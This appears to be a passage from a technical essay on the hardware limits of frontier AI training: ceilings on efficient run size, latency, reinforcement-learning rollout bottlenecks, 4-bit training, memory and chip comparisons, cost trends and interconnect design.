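Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these limits in a mathematical model of the largest run that a given kind of hardware could do efficiently. Their simplified network is a stack of L blocks. Each block has two matrices: one expands a token's data from d_model numbers to d_ff, and the other shrinks it back. A mixture-of-experts version has E such pairs in every block and sends each token through one of them, so:

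parameters = 2 × L × E × d_model × d_ff

The network leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens and various small operations, because they add little arithmetic.

The ceiling depends on the smallest job that keeps a server fully occupied. In that job, the server multiplies a d′ × d′ block of parameters by the data for b′ tokens. With a smaller job, the server takes longer to move the numbers than to multiply them. For a server with eight H100s, the estimates are about 26,400 for d′ and 591 for b′.

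They then divide the work as finely as this allows. Each pipeline stage gets one block of the network, each expert gets its own server or group of servers, and the batch is cut into enough microbatches to avoid idle time. Multiplying the four kinds of parallelism together gives:

most servers = batch × parameters ÷ (4 × L × E × d′² × b′)

A dense model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have about 900 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes best use of compute in the Chinchilla work. With 100 blocks and 4-million-token batches, the formula gives about 22,000 servers, or 180,000 H100s. Even at full speed, that many chips would take almost a week to train the model. The 100,000-chip cluster in earlier examples is already more than half that size, so doubling it would nearly halve the training time, but increasing it tenfold would not cut the time to close to a tenth.

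To find the largest run that fits into a fixed time, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph let the model grow with the compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, training takes 60 × parameters² ÷ E multiply-adds, each worth 2 FLOP. The servers can do a total of servers × C × time, where C is one server's speed in multiply-adds per second. Setting the two equal gives:

largest efficient run = (1 ÷ 960E) × (batch × C × time ÷ (L × d′² × b′))²

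For a dense model trained for three months on H100 servers, the limit is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of that size would train a model with 13 trillion parameters on 250 trillion tokens and use about 2.5 million GPUs.

They checked this with a fuller simulation that searched for the fastest way to divide the work. On H100 servers, utilisation fell below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain once training compute reached 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10^28 FLOP for mixture-of-experts models.

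Faster links and memory would raise this ceiling, but only until latency becomes the limit. Latency is the delay before even the smallest operation can finish. On an A100, the generation of Nvidia chip before the H100, the shortest matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubled this to 9 microseconds to allow for the network. If every job has to last at least that long, the ceiling becomes:

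largest efficient run = (1 ÷ 960E) × (batch × time ÷ (L × latency))² multiply-adds

For the same three-month run, this gives a limit of about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. A laboratory could make each update three times as fast by arranging the chips for speed alone and leaving most of them idle. This would raise the limit ninefold, because the formula squares the time. No number of chips could finish a run above that higher limit in three months.

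| What happens in a three-month dense run | Training compute | Multiple of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data begins to reduce utilisation | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 40 |
| Latency begins to reduce utilisation | 3 × 10^30 FLOP | 6,000 |
| No number of chips is enough | 2 × 10^31 FLOP | 40,000 |

A laboratory would probably run out of money and text before it reached the last two limits. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 3 × 10^30 FLOP would cost $3 trillion to $6 trillion. A run at the final limit would need nearly 9 quadrillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens will be available by 2030, counting images, video and audio.

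### How firm the ceiling is

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that these estimates could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. The formulas square most of their terms, so doubling the batch size or the length of the run raises the ceiling fourfold, and doubling the number of blocks cuts it to a quarter. The ceiling also depends on the fourth power of the block size d′.

They optimistically assume that chips never fail, that every expert gets the same number of tokens, and that memory is always sufficient. When memory runs short, software can discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass. In Tao and colleagues' tests, doing this throughout the model cut throughput by about a fifth.

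They assumed that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute, which now looks too cautious. For models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of training text grows as the square root of compute, so the measurements of 2024 and 2025 imply that the critical batch size grows at close to the fourth root. Using that rate in their formula, with the same starting point of 4 million tokens at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, raises the first ceiling from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. They also considered a still faster growth rate, reported by DeepSeek, under which their simulation scaled efficiently up to 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

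Nvidia's experiments support the same conclusion. Raising the batch size from 4 million to 25 million tokens multiplies the ceiling by 39. But Nvidia used the larger batch for mixture-of-experts models with about ten times as many parameters as each token uses, and the E in the formula reduces the ceiling by a factor of about ten. The net gain is roughly fourfold, or about 60-fold with batches of 100 million tokens.

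Newer hardware also raises the first ceiling. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph extended the H100's fastest links beyond a single server, latency replaced data movement as the tighter limit. The ceiling of 2 × 10^28 therefore applies to one generation of servers with small batches, and laboratories already have ways to exceed it.

### How fast a run could possibly go

The same reasoning gives a minimum time for any run. Each block does two matrix multiplications in each direction, so one update takes at least four times the number of blocks times the latency. Multiplying by the number of updates gives:

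time ≥ 4 × layers × latency × tokens ÷ batch

With 100 layers and 9 microseconds, each update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Training on 15 trillion tokens in 4-million-token batches requires 3.75 million updates, which take at least three and three-quarter hours.

Real runs take weeks because chips and bandwidth are scarce. To train Llama 3 70B in the theoretical minimum time at 40 per cent utilisation, Meta would have needed about 1.2 million H100s. With 4-million-token batches, each chip would then process fewer than four tokens per update, far too few to keep utilisation near 40 per cent. In recent large runs, one matrix multiplication on one chip has typically taken 1 to 10 milliseconds, hundreds of times longer than the minimum.

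A lab that wants to repeat training runs more quickly therefore gains more from extra chips, faster links and larger batches than from lower latency, at least in pre-training.

### Why long answers slow reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the text already exists, so the model can process all its tokens at once. When the model writes its own attempts in reinforcement learning, each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to run through all its layers again for every token. Software can shorten this by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together, but some steps must still happen one after another.

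At 9 microseconds per multiplication, a 100-layer model would need at least 1.8 milliseconds per token, or three minutes for an answer of 100,000 tokens. Actual speeds are usually much lower. At an illustrative 50 tokens a second, the same answer would take 33 minutes, and a thousand updates that each wait for one such answer would take 23 days. Adding chips would let the model generate more answers at once but would hardly speed up the longest one.

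Generating answers takes 50 to 80 per cent of the time in each step of reinforcement learning, according to *DORA* (2026). If generation takes 80 per cent and the laboratory cannot shorten it, speeding up the rest of the step can make training at most 1.25 times faster.

More attempts per update can help, because reinforcement learning tolerates large batches. McCandlish and colleagues expected gradients to be noisier in complex games, where luck affects the outcome and it is hard to tell which action led to success. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 used batches of more than a million time steps. With a larger batch, the chips do more useful work for each period of waiting, but an unusually long answer is also more likely.

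Developers have found several ways to avoid waiting for the slowest answers. *DARTS* (2026) describes systems that start more tasks than they need, continue once enough have finished, and either put the rest aside for a later batch or pause them and resume in the next round. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that in asynchronous systems, some chips generate answers continuously while others update the model whenever enough finished answers have arrived.

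*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls the few very long answers a major bottleneck in reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's system, the same chips alternate between writing answers and training on them. Once enough answers are ready, the chips pause the unfinished ones and switch to training, and the updated model finishes them later. DeepSeek now trains this way in nearly all its reinforcement learning.

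The drawback is that the model learns partly from answers that an older version of itself wrote. *DARTS* warns that this can make training unstable and the finished model worse, so developers have to limit how old the answers can be or correct for their age. An exact rerun also becomes harder, because the answers in each update depend on which ones finish first. A laboratory would have to record and reproduce that order, along with the point at which each unfinished answer passed from one version of the model to the next.

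## Which changes to the chip itself make large runs cheaper

How much a laboratory saves by buying better chips depends on what limited the old ones. Doubling a chip's arithmetic speed doesn't help if its arithmetic units are already idle while waiting for data from memory, and faster memory helps only if they are.

### Arithmetic or memory traffic

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a calculation performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses to explain why chips fall short of their advertised speeds, turns it into a limit:

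highest speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, this limit rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then stays flat. Only faster memory raises the limit where the line slopes, and only faster arithmetic raises it where the line is flat.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the corner for an H100. With 8-bit numbers, the chip can do about 10^15 multiply-adds per second, each counted as 2 FLOP, while its high-bandwidth memory delivers 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. To run at its full arithmetic rate, the chip must therefore do about 299 multiply-adds for every byte delivered.

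Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes M × K × N multiply-adds. At one byte per number, reading the two matrices and writing the result moves MK + KN + MN bytes. To keep the chip busy, the sides must satisfy:

1/M + 1/N + 1/K ≤ 1/299

If all three sides are equal, each must be at least 3 × 299, or about 900, for the chip to reach its peak speed. With sides of 300, the intensity is only 100, so the chip runs at a third of that speed.

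Splitting a job among chips gives each chip a smaller block, which lowers the intensity. A multiplication with sides of 1,200 has an intensity of 400, which is above the corner. If eight chips share it, each gets a block with sides of 600 and an intensity of 200, so memory traffic limits each chip to two thirds of its peak.

The minimum size is almost the same with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, because an H100 does half as many operations per second and also moves half as many numbers per second. A smaller number format can therefore speed up training whether arithmetic or data movement is the limit.

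### Training with smaller numbers

Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply matrices twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16. Four-bit multiplication is four times as fast as 16-bit on the GB200 version and six times as fast on the GB300, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's report on its own 4-bit training method.

A 4-bit number in this format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or one of their negatives. To cover a useful range, the software groups numbers into blocks of 16 and divides each block by a scaling factor that maps its largest number to 6. If the largest is 0.12, the factor is 0.02. A value of 0.046 then becomes 2.3 and rounds to 2, which converts back to 0.04 when multiplied by the factor. A value of 0.004 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. Training in 8 bits works similarly, but its finer steps allow much larger blocks.

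One unusually large number reduces the precision of all the others in its block, so smaller blocks limit how many numbers are affected. The competing MXFP4 format uses blocks of 32 and rounds each scaling factor to a power of two. In Nvidia's test on a model with 8 billion parameters, MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more tokens to reach the same loss.

Rounding everything to 4 bits makes training fail. Nvidia traced the problem to the last few layers and recommends keeping about 15 per cent of the matrix layers in a more precise format. It also rounds gradients at random, so that 2.3 becomes 2 seven times in ten and 3 otherwise. The errors then average out instead of pushing the parameters in the same direction at every step. Before some multiplications, the software mixes neighbouring numbers to spread out extreme values.

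The main copy of the parameters stays in 32 bits. A single update is usually far smaller than the gap between two 4-bit values, so rounding this copy to 4 bits would erase most updates.

Nvidia tested the method by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in 4 bits and once in 8. The 4-bit loss was less than 1 per cent higher than the 8-bit loss for most of the run and slightly over 1.5 per cent higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 and the 8-bit model 62.62. On coding, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7 and the 8-bit model 59.5. Nvidia suspects the coding gap is noise in the tests, but it can't rule out a real weakness with only one run of each kind.

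Later runs narrowed the gap in loss. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are used for each token. Nvidia trained it in 4 bits on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than Llama 3 70B. At three points Nvidia copied a checkpoint, switched the copy to 16-bit arithmetic and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The average gap in loss was below 0.4 per cent. These branches can't show how good the model would have been if Nvidia had trained it in 16 bits from the start. But they helped narrow down the cause when training later became unstable, because switching to 16 bits did not fix it.

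A lower loss doesn't always produce better test scores. For the smaller model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia tried switching from 4-bit to 8-bit precision late in training. The loss improved, but none of the test scores showed a lasting gain, so the company used 4-bit precision throughout.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit recipes on models with 8 billion and about 30 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The best recipe finished with losses about 1.2 and 0.8 per cent higher than those of 16-bit training. When every matrix layer of the 8-billion-parameter model was in 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens, although an earlier study had successfully trained small models without any high-precision layers.

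Short tests also ranked the recipes wrongly, because weaker recipes often looked better at first and the order did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. A lab can use a short run to rule out a number format that fails immediately, but not to choose between two that seem to work.

Agrusa and colleagues trained one recipe three times to measure chance variation. The final losses differed by less than 0.07 per cent, far less than the gaps between recipes. Test scores varied much more, with the three versions of the 8-billion-parameter model about 3 points apart on MMLU-Pro, where they scored around 30. The recipe with the lower loss scored 2 points worse on that test, which could easily be chance. At the rental prices used earlier, each repeat of that model would cost about $50,000 to $100,000.

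### How much 4-bit training saves

The layers that stay in higher precision limit the saving. If they do 15 per cent of the arithmetic, and matrix multiplication takes all the time, the speed-up over pure 16-bit training is:

| Chip | 4-bit speed relative to 16-bit | Speed-up with 15% in 16 bits | Speed-up with 15% in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 4 × | 2.8 × | 3.5 × |
| GB300 | 6 × | 3.4 × | 4.6 × |
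| Rubin | 8.75 × | 4.0 × | 7.6 × |

On Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, the 15 per cent of layers kept in 16 bits would take about 60 per cent of the running time. Moving those layers to 8 bits would save more time than further speeding up the 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's 2025 report already lists 8 bits as an option for them.

A worse loss also adds to the cost of a run, because the laboratory needs more data to make up for it. In the comparison with MXFP4, closing a gap of about one percentage point took 36 per cent more tokens. At that rate, a gap of 0.4 per cent would take about 13 per cent more tokens, and a gap of 1.5 per cent about 59 per cent more. This conversion is rough, because it comes from one small model and loss gets harder to reduce as models improve.

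Even with the larger penalty, 4-bit training still beats 16-bit training on a GB200. But many laboratories already train in 8 bits, and a 4-bit run with 15 per cent of its layers in 16 bits is only about 1.4 times as fast as an 8-bit run. A 59 per cent penalty would more than cancel this gain, while a 13 per cent penalty would leave a modest saving. For these laboratories, the value of 4-bit training depends on keeping the loss gap as small as Nvidia did with Nemotron 3 Ultra.

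### More memory and faster memory

Smaller number formats save less memory than you might expect. In Nvidia's recipe, the main parameters, the gradients and Adam's two running averages all stay in 32 bits, which takes 16 bytes per parameter. A 16-bit working copy of the parameters adds 2 bytes and a 4-bit copy adds a little over half a byte, so going from 16 to 4 bits shrinks the total by only 8 per cent. The chips must also store intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them.

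At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 200 H100s or 56 Rubin chips. With more memory per chip, the laboratory can split the model into fewer pieces, so each chip multiplies larger blocks and exchanges less data with the others.

Memory capacity is less of a constraint in the largest pre-training runs. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 8,000 terabytes of memory, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe memory in large clusters as abundant. Extra capacity helps more in smaller experiments and in reinforcement learning.

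Reinforcement learning depends on memory speed because the model has to generate text, and for every new token the chip must read all the parameters that the token uses. For a 70-billion-parameter model stored in 8 bits, that means reading 70 gigabytes, which takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds. The matrix arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds at full speed, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

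A laboratory can reduce this waste by generating many answers at once, because the chip can then use each reading of the parameters for all of them. An H100 would need to generate about 300 answers at a time for the arithmetic to take as long as the reading, according to the roofline calculation.

Long answers make it harder to generate many at once. The model stores intermediate values for every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Each answer has its own cache, which the chip has to read separately. For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 164 kilobytes per token in 8 bits, or 16 gigabytes for an answer of 100,000 tokens. Eight H100s have room for the model and about 35 such answers, while eight Rubin chips have room for about 136.

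When the model trains on the finished answers, the chip can process all their tokens together, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) calculates that training on 32 times as many answers on one chip takes 32 times as long, with no gain in efficiency. Larger batches do speed up generation, until the caches fill the memory or the chip reaches its maximum throughput.

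Memory bandwidth is the main limit on generation speed, according to *SortedRL* (2026). If generation takes 70 per cent of the time and depends entirely on bandwidth, doubling the bandwidth makes reinforcement learning 1.5 times as fast, compared with 1.2 times for doubling the arithmetic speed.

Real gains may be smaller because, as *EfficientRollout* (2026) points out, fewer answers remain to share each reading of the parameters as the shorter ones finish. A second, smaller model that guesses upcoming tokens can help, but *NgramRL* (2026) notes that it needs space in memory that is already full.

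Software can also waste bandwidth, so buying faster memory doesn't guarantee faster generation. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters generating one answer at a time. A cheap Nvidia L4 chip reached 81 per cent of its peak bandwidth, but an H100 reached only 27 per cent. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but used less than four times as much. A laboratory generating hundreds of answers together should do better.

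### On-chip memory and specialised chips

Designers can also enlarge the fast memory on the chip itself, called SRAM, but it takes up area that could otherwise hold arithmetic units.

Google now makes one chip, the TPU 8t, for large-scale pre-training and another, the TPU 8i, for generating text, including in reinforcement learning. According to Tom's Hardware, the 8t has 25 per cent more 4-bit arithmetic, while the 8i has a third more memory, a third more bandwidth and three times the SRAM. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* explains that the company sized the 8i's SRAM to fit the key-value caches of reasoning models. Google, which builds chips for its own training runs, has thus prioritised arithmetic for pre-training and memory for generation, consistent with the roofline model.

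The TPU 8t also tests itself for faults during idle cycles, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). This could catch some of the silent errors that make large runs hard to trust.

Amazon has gone further in separating the two kinds of work with Trainium3SR, a chip introduced in December 2026 that has no HBM and only generates text. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) reports a bandwidth of 41 petabytes per second for a whole system, about as much as 2,100 Rubin chips get from their HBM. Amazon's Ergo model generates more than 400 tokens per second on ordinary Trainium3 chips and up to 2,200 with the new chips. A 100,000-token answer would take 45 seconds instead of about four minutes. Amazon is selling this as a faster service for customers, but it would also shorten the wait for the longest answers in reinforcement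 learning.

There is less evidence about training on other chip designs. Cerebras makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, with a very large amount of SRAM. For their study of batch size, its researchers trained models far smaller than frontier ones. Head Topics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* describes Cerebras and Groq, another maker of SRAM-based chips, as gaining ground in serving models, not in training them.

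TPUs have a much stronger record, since Google trains its Gemini models on them. One Trainium3 customer, the start-up Odyssey, said it got 3.5 times the performance per dollar when training its Odyssey-3 model, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target* (2026). Without a description of the comparison, that figure is little help in estimating what another laboratory would save.

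### How the current chips compare

The table gives peak arithmetic speeds in petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP) per second.

| Chip | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 2 | – | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 5 | 10 | 192 | 8 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 5 | 15 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19.2 |
| Google TPU 8t | – | 12.6 | 216 | 6.5 |
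| Google TPU 8i | – | 10.1 | 288 | 8.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.3 | – | 96 | 2.9 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 144 | 4.9 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT (due 2027) | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |

The Rubin figures come from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware and 3DTested list the figures for Blackwell and Trainium2, and AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) describes Trainium3. The sources for Huawei are Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) and DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var* (2026).

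Arithmetic speed in small number formats has grown fastest. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed rose 8.8-fold, bandwidth 5.7-fold and memory capacity 3.6-fold. If a laboratory also moves from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, the total rise in peak arithmetic speed is 17.5-fold. But 16-bit speed only quadrupled, so a laboratory that repeats an old run in its original 16-bit format misses much of the improvement.

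Amazon's chips follow the same order. Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, will have ten times the 4-bit speed of Trainium3, five times the bandwidth and twice the memory, according to Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman (quoted in Goldstuck, *AWS re:Invent*). Huawei is an exception because it plans to increase bandwidth the most, giving the 960DT 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950DT and twice the arithmetic speed and memory.

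Newer Nvidia chips need larger matrix multiplications to reach full speed, because their arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth. For square matrices of 8-bit numbers, the minimum side length has risen from about 900 on the H100 to 1,370 on Rubin. It would have risen less if Rubin had the 22 terabytes per second that Tom's Hardware reported at its launch in January 2026, instead of the 19.2 that Nvidia now lists. On the Ascend 950DT, the minimum is only about 375. That chip is much slower than Nvidia's, but its bandwidth is high relative to its arithmetic speed, which suits text generation.

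Peak speeds overstate what a laboratory gains in practice. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month with a quarter as many chips as the GB200 would need. Amazon, which rents out Rubin servers, puts their training performance at nearly twice that of GB300 servers, although their peak 8-bit speed is 3.5 times as high. Newer chips also contain more silicon and cost more. A GB200 has two full-size pieces of silicon in one package, while an H100 has one.

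### What a dollar and a watt buy

For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. It grew about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

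This is faster than the 35 per cent a year used in the earlier estimate of the best run length. With the new figure and the same progress in algorithms, the best length falls from 8.6 months to 8.0.

Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its number format, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers with half as many bits counts as no better. The 49 per cent therefore excludes savings from smaller formats, but a laboratory can halve the number of bits only a few times.

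The average also hides large differences between chips. Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025. But Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar rate. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman's Epoch AI analysis from before Blackwell's release, found that efficiency doubled every two years. Google's TPU 8t delivers about twice the performance per watt of the previous generation. Energy is a small part of a frontier model's cost, so the main benefit is that a site with a fixed power supply can do more computing.

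Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt site could run 40,000 Rubin chips. At 40 per cent utilisation and 8-bit precision, those chips would finish a 10^26-FLOP run in about four days. The same run takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

### Why cheaper arithmetic has not made repeats common

At 49 per cent a year, the time until a given run costs a tenth as much is:

years = ln 10 ÷ ln 1.49 ≈ 5.8

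Epoch AI's interval implies 4.5 to 7.5 years for a tenfold fall in cost. A 10^26-FLOP run that costs $105 million to $210 million today would cost about $10 million to $21 million in late 2032. A laboratory that also moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, and got the full doubling in speed, would reach the same saving in about four years, though it would no longer be repeating quite the same recipe. A tenfold improvement in energy efficiency takes 6.8 years at 40 per cent a year.

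The compute used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year, much faster than this. Dividing five by 1.49 gives a 3.4-fold annual rise in the cost of repeating the newest run, close to the 3.5-fold rise in training costs that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports.

Budgets are growing at about the same pace as the cost of a frontier run. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Repeating a frontier run therefore takes roughly the same share of a laboratory's budget as before, and the reasons to spend the money on something else are just as strong.

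The largest runs can't keep growing fivefold a year for long. If they did so until 2032, each would be about 11,000 times the size of Grok 4's training run and cost roughly a trillion dollars. Once growth in frontier compute falls below 49 per cent a year, better chips will start to make even the newest runs cheaper to repeat.

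## How interconnects limit or relieve large runs

A chip that computes twice as fast finishes its share of each step in half the time, so the network has half as long to deliver the next numbers. Links have improved more slowly than arithmetic. From the H100 to Rubin, Nvidia made 8-bit arithmetic 8.8 times as fast but only quadrupled the speed of NVLink, which connects chips in the same scale-up domain.

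### Which traffic needs the fastest links

An H100 can receive about 450 gigabytes per second from the other chips in its server over NVLink, but only 50 from the rest of the cluster over the scale-out network. Tensor parallelism needs the faster links, but even there a chip whose block of the matrix is too small spends more time receiving than multiplying. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the smallest efficient side length at:

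side = 4 × arithmetic speed ÷ (3 × network bandwidth)

Speed is measured in multiply-adds per second and bandwidth in numbers per second. For an H100 working in 16 bits, the minimum block is about 2,900 on a side over NVLink and 26,400 over the scale-out network. The large matrices in each layer of Llama 3 70B measure 8,192 by 28,672, so by this rule about 27 chips could share one over links as fast as NVLink. Over the scale-out network, the whole matrix is smaller than the minimum block, so splitting it would leave chips waiting for data.

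Data parallelism can work over slower links because its replicas exchange gradients once per step, and a chip can send the gradients of the last layers while it computes those of earlier ones. A chip that holds the gradients of a billion parameters in 16 bits receives about 4 gigabytes per step, which takes 80 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second. By comparison, a step in DeepSeek's training of V3 lasted 20 seconds.

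Meta arranged the training of Llama 4 so that tensor-parallel traffic stays on the fastest links, expert and pipeline traffic may go further, and data-parallel traffic crosses the whole cluster. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network, which joins more than 100,000 GPUs in several neighbouring buildings. The delay between GPUs in different racks is 7 times that within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones of a building and 30 times between buildings.

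### One token's route through the experts

Expert parallelism also needs fast links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes what the model's developers learned about hardware, in enough detail for a reader to follow a single token.

Most of V3's 61 layers contain 256 experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. About 7,000 numbers represent each token. In each of these layers, a small router scores the 256 experts and picks eight. The chip that holds the token sends a copy of its numbers to each of the eight and to the shared expert. At 8 bits per number, each of the nine copies takes 7 kilobytes. Each expert multiplies the numbers by its own matrices and returns a result of the same length in 16 bits, which takes 14 kilobytes. The first chip adds up the nine results, weighted by the router's scores, and the token moves on to the next layer.

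All the chips do this at once for their own tokens, so each one sends data to and receives data from many others, a pattern called all-to-all. With 32 tokens per chip, each chip moves about 6 megabytes per layer. That takes 121 microseconds at 50 gigabytes per second, but 6.7 microseconds in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack whose 72 GPUs can each send 900 gigabytes per second to the others.

When the model generates text, it repeats the exchange in every layer for each new token. DeepSeek alternates two groups of tokens so the chips can compute on one while the other is in transit. Even under ideal conditions, the slower network limits each answer to 67 tokens per second. The NVL72 would allow about 1,200 in theory, ignoring latency. Zhao and colleagues measured a delay of 3.3 microseconds for even a tiny message over NVLink. Adding that delay to both halves of the exchange would cut the limit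 to about 600.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the exchange of data between chips often has to wait for its slowest part. The experts that receive the most data delay the rest, and if many chips send to the same chip at once, data piles up in the switch and can delay unrelated traffic. On the H800, the version of the H100 that DeepSeek used, the GPU's own processors also have to forward data, convert number formats and add up results. During training, up to 20 of the chip's 132 processors did this work instead of the model's arithmetic.

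In training, each chip has thousands of tokens to send at once, so bandwidth matters more than delay. Suppose a chip has 4,096 tokens, and each token uses eight experts on eight different servers. At the 40 gigabytes per second that DeepSeek gets in practice, the exchange would take about 17 milliseconds per layer, while the forward arithmetic for the same tokens takes only about 12 milliseconds at the chips' average speed.

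DeepSeek therefore restricted the router. It put 32 experts on each of eight servers and let each token use at most four servers. Each server a token uses receives one copy over the scale-out network and passes it between its GPUs over NVLink, which is about four times as fast as that network on an H800. This cuts the scale-out transfer to under 9 milliseconds, short enough to overlap with computation. DeepSeek tested such techniques on smaller models, made a few adjustments at large scale and then combined them in a single full run. It has no full-size model with unrestricted routing to compare with V3, so it is unclear whether the restriction made V3 worse.

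### Switches, grids and optical cables

Nvidia connects all the chips in a domain through switches, so any chip can use its full bandwidth to reach any other. The domain grew from 8 chips in an H100 server to 72 in a Blackwell or Rubin rack, and Nvidia's planned Kyber racks will hold 144 GPU packages. The links inside the 72-chip racks are copper, which uses little power but carries such fast signals only a metre or two. That short reach is one reason for packing so many chips into a single rack.

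Google's three-dimensional grid of TPUs is a torus, meaning that its opposite faces are also connected. The design needs no packet switches inside the pod and can grow to thousands of chips. It works well for combining gradients, because each chip only has to pass partial sums to the next. It works less well for all-to-all traffic, because a message to a distant chip uses capacity on every link along the way.

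In a cube of 4,096 chips, 16 on a side, the average message crosses 12 links. An all-to-all exchange therefore takes about 12 times as long as it would through switches with the same total bandwidth per chip. In a 64-chip cube, the average message crosses only three links, so keeping the experts of one layer close together makes their exchange faster.

Google joins these 64-chip cubes with optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer beams of light between fibres. By moving the mirrors, it can change which cubes are directly connected and replace a cube that contains a faulty chip. Changing the connections takes about ten seconds, according to Google's 2023 report on the first Gemini models.

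Huawei compensates for its slower chips by joining more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips through switches and optical cables. The Atlas 950, which Huawei scheduled for late 2026, is designed to link 8,192. It is unclear when the company can make these systems in large numbers.

| Scale-up domain | Chips | Total memory (terabytes) | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 8 | 0.64 | Switched |
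| Nvidia GB200 rack | 72 | 14 | Switched |
| Nvidia GB300 or Rubin rack | 72 | 21 | Switched |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 49 | Switched |
| Google TPU v5p pod | 8,960 | 860 | Torus |
| Huawei Atlas 950 (planned) | 8,192 | 1,180 | Switched |

### How large a model fits in a domain

A domain's memory sets a rough limit on the size of the models it can serve efficiently. If 4-bit parameters fill half of the memory and key-value caches fill the other half, each terabyte has room for a trillion parameters. A GB300 rack could then serve a model with about 21 trillion parameters, and an H100 server could serve one with 0.64 trillion.

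Forum estimates are similar, at about 1 trillion for eight-chip servers, some of which have newer chips with more memory, and 20 to 25 trillion for 72-chip racks. A more speculative forum guess for the racks of 2028 is 400 trillion, which by the same rule would require almost 20 times the memory of a GB300 rack.

A model that exceeds the limit can still run, but more slowly or at higher cost. DeepSeek serves V3 by spreading its experts over many eight-chip servers, which makes communication between the chips slower.

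Training depends less on the total memory of one domain. At 16 bytes per parameter, a GB300 rack has room for the training state of 1.3 trillion parameters, before counting intermediate values. A laboratory can train a larger model by giving each rack a different group of layers, because this method, called pipeline parallelism, sends little data between racks. But chips that split a layer's matrices or divide up its experts need to be in the same domain.

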